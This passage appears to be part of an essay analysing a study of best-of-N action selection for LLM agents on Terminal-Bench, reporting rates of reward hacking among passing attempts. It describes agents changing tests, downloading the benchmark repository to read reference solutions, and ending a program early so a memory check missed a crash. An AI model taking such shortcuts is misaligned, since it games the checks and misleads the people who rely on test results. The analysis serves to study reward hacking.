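The best evidence that more selection needn't increase cheating comes from agents working in a computer terminal. Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, let one model propose N actions at each turn while a second model chose which to carry out. They tested N = 4 and N = 8 on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, four times each, with two proposing models and two selecting models. Automatic tests at the end of each attempt determined whether it passed.

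A third model then searched all 2,300 passing attempts for reward hacking, such as changing the tests or downloading the published solution. It had access to the task files, the reference solution and the full record of each attempt.

| Setting | Passing attempts | Judged reward hacking | Share | 95% interval (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 430 | 4 | 0.9% | 0.3% to 2.4% |
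| N = 4 | 931 | 9 | 1.0% | 0.4% to 1.8% |
| N = 8 | 939 | 4 | 0.4% | 0.1% to 1.1% |

Only 17 attempts were judged to be hacks, and their share didn't increase from N = 4 to N = 8. Selection also raised the pass rate, from 73% to about 77% for the stronger proposing model and from 48% to 55% for the weaker one at N = 8. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that the gains came from legitimate solutions. With so few hacks, the intervals are wide, and they should be wider because repeated attempts at the same task are not independent. The study would therefore have missed a moderate rise or fall in the share of hacks.

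Hacks are also only some of the bad programs that were approved. The judge looked for shortcuts, so it didn't count programs that took none but had a fault the tests missed. The judge was a version of one of the two selecting models and might overlook the same things as that model, although it flagged similar numbers for both, seven and six.

For a wide search, the purpose of the selection matters more than these details. The selecting model was told to choose the action most likely to make genuine progress. It had no goal of its own that conflicted with the task, so it was closer to a planner that tries to avoid bad plans than to one that looks for them. For such a planner, the arithmetic implies a flat or falling error rate.

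Selecting actions for progress can go wrong. On one task with ambiguous instructions, the selecting model picked an action that tried to reach the benchmark's public repository, reasoning that the source code probably defined the expected answer. It then chose actions that downloaded the repository and read the reference solution. This happened once in 1,870 passing attempts with selection.

A search with n = 8 candidates also gives little information about rare exploits. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is an exploit that passes, and the planner takes it whenever it appears. At n = 8, this happens on 0.08% of tasks, so a trial with 939 attempts would have a 47% chance of containing no cases. The rate rises to 9.5% at n = 1,000 and 63% at n = 10,000.

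With N = 8, an attempt took about 35 turns, so the selecting model compared about 280 actions in total, more than N alone suggests. But it never chose among hundreds of finished solutions, and the tests were run on only one solution per attempt. So the result doesn't apply to a planner that completes a thousand solutions and picks its favourite among those that pass.

At least 12 of the 17 flagged attempts came from five tasks, including one where agents ended a program early so that the memory check missed the crash. In a wide enough search, a planner that looked for shortcuts and could find the same ones would use them on at least these five tasks, which make up 5.6% of the benchmark. Without selection, the share of the 712 attempts that passed by reward hacking was about a tenth of that.
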